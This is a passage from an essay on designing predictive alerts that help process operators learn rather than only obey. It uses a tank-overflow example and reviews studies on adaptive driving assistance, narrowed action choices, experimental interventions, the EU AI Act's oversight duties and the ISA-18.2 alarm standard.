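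The assistant in this experiment also had an exact record of what each person had read, whereas software in a control room would have to estimate it. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes software in development that makes this estimate from where people look. The software monitors a similar drone display and selects which values to highlight. During training, it loses points for every highlight and for every difference between the real values and what the operator believes them to be. In one example, it removed its highlights as soon as the operator had looked at the right icons, although the wind was still dangerously strong.

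The operators in that work are simulated and are assumed to know any value they look at. That assumption is unsafe, because some of the students studied by Manzey and colleagues looked at every reading that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and still followed the diagnosis. The software also does not yet account for whether an operator who knows that the tank is at 64 cm can predict where the level is heading. Klößner and colleagues want later versions to do so, and they plan tests with real people.

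### Help that shrinks as skill grows

Some driving software goes further and adapts to what people can do. In Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, a computer shares the controls of a simulated car with a learner:

control = α × expert's input + (1 − α) × learner's input.

With α at 0.8, the car mostly drives itself, and learners may credit themselves with a good lap that they had little to do with. The researchers therefore estimate how "learnable" each situation is from the difference between the results people get with help and without it. They scale this to lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the help accordingly:

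new α = α × (1 − learnability).

When α is 0.8 and learnability is 0.75, the help drops to 0.2. The software also steers the car towards learnable situations, while still giving weight to driving well.

The tank illustrates the idea behind this method. With the level rising 2 cm a minute and a 4-minute valve, the operator can hardly go wrong at 50 cm, and at 76 cm the tank will overflow whatever the operator does. Between about 64 and 72 cm, the outcome depends on when the operator acts. A training simulator that followed this method would repeatedly bring the operator into that range and then withhold its advice.

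Sixty people, mostly university students, took part in two experiments. In the first, 30 people drove two laps of a racetrack alone, practised for two laps with adaptive help, constant help or no help, and then drove two more alone. Those who practised with adaptive help cut their lap times about five times as much as those with constant help. Those who practised without help improved their lap times the most, but they had about twice as many collisions in practice as the adaptive group and made less progress towards driving smoothly and like an expert.

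In the second experiment, 30 people learned parallel parking and then parked unaided, first from the practised angle and then from a new one. The adaptive help had its clearest advantage from the new angle, where the gain was more than seven times that from constant help. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the gain from constant help was close to zero. Still, an advantage in unfamiliar conditions is what we would hope to see if people had learned how a car responds rather than a fixed sequence of movements.

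Of the design studies here, this one comes closest to testing learning, since it had both an unaided test and a change of conditions. However, each method had only ten people per task, and everything took place within about an hour. The estimate of learnability is also debatable, because it rests on the assumption that people can learn wherever help makes a big difference. If a beginner crashes on every attempt at a bend that the assisted car takes easily, the difference is large, but the bend may be too hard for that beginner to learn from yet. The help also came through the steering and pedals, so applying the result to alerts is a guess.

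At the tank, the same principle could mean giving the alert later as the operator improves. An alert at 64 cm leaves 4 minutes to spare, one at 68 cm leaves 2, and one at 70 cm leaves 1. The alert should move to the next level only after the operator passes a test on runs without it, for example by predicting within 2 cm where the level will stop in nine runs out of ten. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people's results while help was available overstated what they could do alone.

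Few plants would withdraw an alert permanently, so operators also need regular practice without it. A plant could hide the ordinary alert on certain shifts and keep a backup at 70 cm. But operators don't necessarily learn from working unaided. The Polish doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, and found fewer growths in them than they had before they began using AI. Nobody told them what they had missed, so they had little to learn from. After an unaided shift, operators should compare when they acted with when the hidden alert would have sounded. None of these studies shows how often operators need such practice, but a plant could find out by testing them at longer and longer intervals until their scores begin to fall.

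### Offering several actions instead of one

An alert can also offer a short list of sensible actions and leave the choice to the operator. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent removed some of the possible moves, and the player chose from the rest. Players with this support did about 30 per cent better than players on their own and a little over 2 per cent better than the AI agent playing alone.

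Straitouri and colleagues trained an agent to play the game by itself, with a penalty for every patch of forest that caught fire. They limited it to putting water on burning patches next to healthy ones. The support system used this agent to narrow the players' choices, and a second program adjusted how much choice the players had to get the best results.

The number of options that best helps players win the game may not best help them learn it. Players are just following instructions if the list has one action, and they get no help if it has every action. With a list between those extremes, they practise comparing reasonable options but never find out why the others were left out. For example, a trainee who chooses between closing the tank's inlet and opening a drain gets no chance to discover that halving the inflow would have been too little. Showing the rejected actions with a reason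 beside each might fix this. Testing that would require players to return to the full set of moves after training with the short list.

### Finding out which alerts were false

An operator who acts on every alert never discovers which ones were false. Herrmann (2025) suggests in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that interventions can also serve as experiments. In his example, a plant operator gets an alert to replace a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. She has a spare ready, so she leaves the old pump running to see whether it fails. She might also raise the alert's threshold temporarily, then check whether the new setting would still have caught past failures.

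Herrmann wants software to make such changes temporary, so that nobody has to remember to reverse them. When nuclear operators changed alarm settings themselves, one danger was that the next shift might inherit the new settings without knowing the reason for them. Temporary changes would avoid this.

An operator can run a mild version of this experiment on the tank. When the alert comes at 64 cm, an operator with a 4-minute valve can wait 3 minutes and still close it safely at 70 cm. If the inflow stops by itself during the wait, the operator learns that the alert was false. If it doesn't, the operator has lost only some of the safety margin.

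Operators must let many alerts run without acting to learn precisely how accurate the alerts are. Suppose 70 per cent of alerts are true and an operator lets 20 of them run. The share that turned out true could easily be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. After 100 alerts the range would narrow to about 61 to 79 per cent, but about 70 tanks would have overflowed. Only a simulator, or a plant where mistakes do very little harm, can produce that many examples. Elsewhere, software could use the inflow after the valve closed to estimate what would have happened, as long as the display makes clear that this is an estimate.

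### When there is no time to learn

In an emergency, several of these principles can conflict with safety. An operator with 30 seconds to act should not have to answer a question about the valve's lag. If the right action is known, the alert should probably display an instruction to take it, even if the operator learns nothing from it.

In the nuclear simulator results, ecological displays made almost no difference when procedures covered the fault, so a good prescription may reduce performance only slightly on problems that somebody has anticipated. When a problem is both unanticipated and urgent, operators have no reliable instruction and no time for an explanation. They must then depend on what they learned beforehand, which is the best reason to spend quiet periods on practice.

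Prescriptions can also be wrong, and people may follow them anyway, as pilots did in Sarter and Schroeder's icing study. A simple safeguard is to include the main assumption in the instruction, as in "Close the valve now (4-minute lag)". An operator who saw the valve take 10 minutes yesterday can then object. After the emergency, the crew can replay the event, pause it at the alert and discuss what would have happened without the instruction.

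Adapting alerts to each operator also makes them less predictable. If the software omits whatever it predicts the operator already knows, silence can mean either that all is well or that the software withheld an alert. Two colleagues might also get different messages about the same tank. Safety-critical alerts should therefore probably always sound at the same point and use the same words, and only the accompanying explanation should vary.

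Some of these principles would be too burdensome for operators who get frequent false alerts. In the plant described earlier, which had 585 alerts, 85 per cent of them false, an operator who had to make a forecast each time would soon type in anything to clear the screen. Asking for a forecast at one alert in ten, chosen at random, would still yield about 58 forecasts and give operators less reason to stop trying.

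### What European law and the alarm standard require

As Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Article 14 applies to a predictive alert only if the alert is a high-risk AI system or part of one.

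These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can understand them, but it does not require anyone to test whether they do. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A company could meet both requirements with a good manual and a course, and still not know whether its operators would notice that an alert had started to come too late.

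Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also say that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they should. Harm reduction is easier to measure than understanding, but like any measure of performance, it can't show whether the overseer understands the system.

ISA-18.2, an International Society of Automation standard for alarms in process industries such as chemicals, reserves the word "alarm" for signals that need a timely response from the operator. It calls for plants to review their alarms and record each one's purpose, including what happens if nobody responds and what the operator should do. It also covers training, but it does not call for testing what operators can do without their alarms or whether they understand the process.

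Alarm records would still be useful for teaching. Designers can use the recorded response to tell operators what to do, and the recorded cause, consequence and time available to explain why. The narrow definition of an alarm as something that requires a response also suggests that a forecast meant only to help people learn belongs on a trend display, where it won't compete with real alarms.

### How to evaluate a new alert

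Since neither the law nor the standard supplies a test, a company that wants to know what its alert teaches must run one. The tank can serve as a model. Beginners would practise on a simulator in which the level rises by 1, 2 or 3 cm a minute from 30 cm, and the valve takes 4 minutes to act. In 30 per cent of runs, the inflow would stop by itself before the tank overflowed. Chance would assign each person to one of four groups:

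- **No alert:** only the level gauge.
- **Alert only:** "Overflow expected in 8 minutes."
- **Alert with explanation:** the same, plus "The level keeps rising for 4 minutes after you close the valve."
- **Alert with prescribed action:** the same alert, plus "Close the valve now."

Because the inflow varies, the alert sounds at 72, 64 or 56 cm, so nobody can replace it with a single memorised level. Thirty runs at ten times normal speed would take about an hour and a half, but a 4-minute lag would shrink to 24 seconds, which is easier to learn than the real lag.

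Everyone would then take an unaided test at rates they had not practised, such as 1.5, 2.5 and 4 cm a minute. At these rates, the latest safe levels for closing the valve are 74, 70 and 64 cm respectively. The score should also count the minutes of filling lost by closing the valve too early, since someone who always closes it at 40 cm never spills anything.

In the third stage, the valve's lag changes to 10 minutes. Participants see the new lag once, so that they have a fair chance to adapt, and then run the tank without an alert. The plain alert then returns for everyone, still 8 minutes before an overflow and therefore always 2 minutes too late. This stage most clearly separates people who understand the lag from those who have learned to wait for the alert, because only the first group will act before it sounds and avoid a spill.

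At each stage, participants would also answer questions without touching the controls. For example, they might be asked where the level will stop if it is at 50 cm, rising by 3 cm a minute, and they close the valve now. The answer is 62 cm with the usual valve and 80 cm with the slow one. Their answers would show whether those who spilled had misjudged the tank or had understood it but reacted too late.

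| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The prescription group does well with the usual valve and badly with the slow one, while the explanation group copes with both | The prescription taught a rule and the explanation taught the lag |
| All three alert groups do worse than the no-alert group once the alert has gone | The alert took away useful practice |
| The alert-only group does as well as the explanation group throughout | People can discover the lag for themselves by watching |
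| Every group spills with the slow valve | Nobody learned the dynamics well enough, or one demonstration was too little |

The experiment needs about 63 people in each of its four groups, or 252 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Comparing every pair of groups, with a strict correction for making six comparisons, would require about 97 people in each. Half of the participants should take the tests the next day and the other half a month later, because a first test would give people practice for a second. Comparing the groups equally well at both times would require twice as many people.

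A plant with a dozen operators can't do this, but it could give them the unaided and slow-valve tests on a simulator before it installs the alert, and repeat both six months later with new cases. If their scores fell, the operators would need practice before the alert next failed, even though the tests wouldn't prove that the alert caused the decline.
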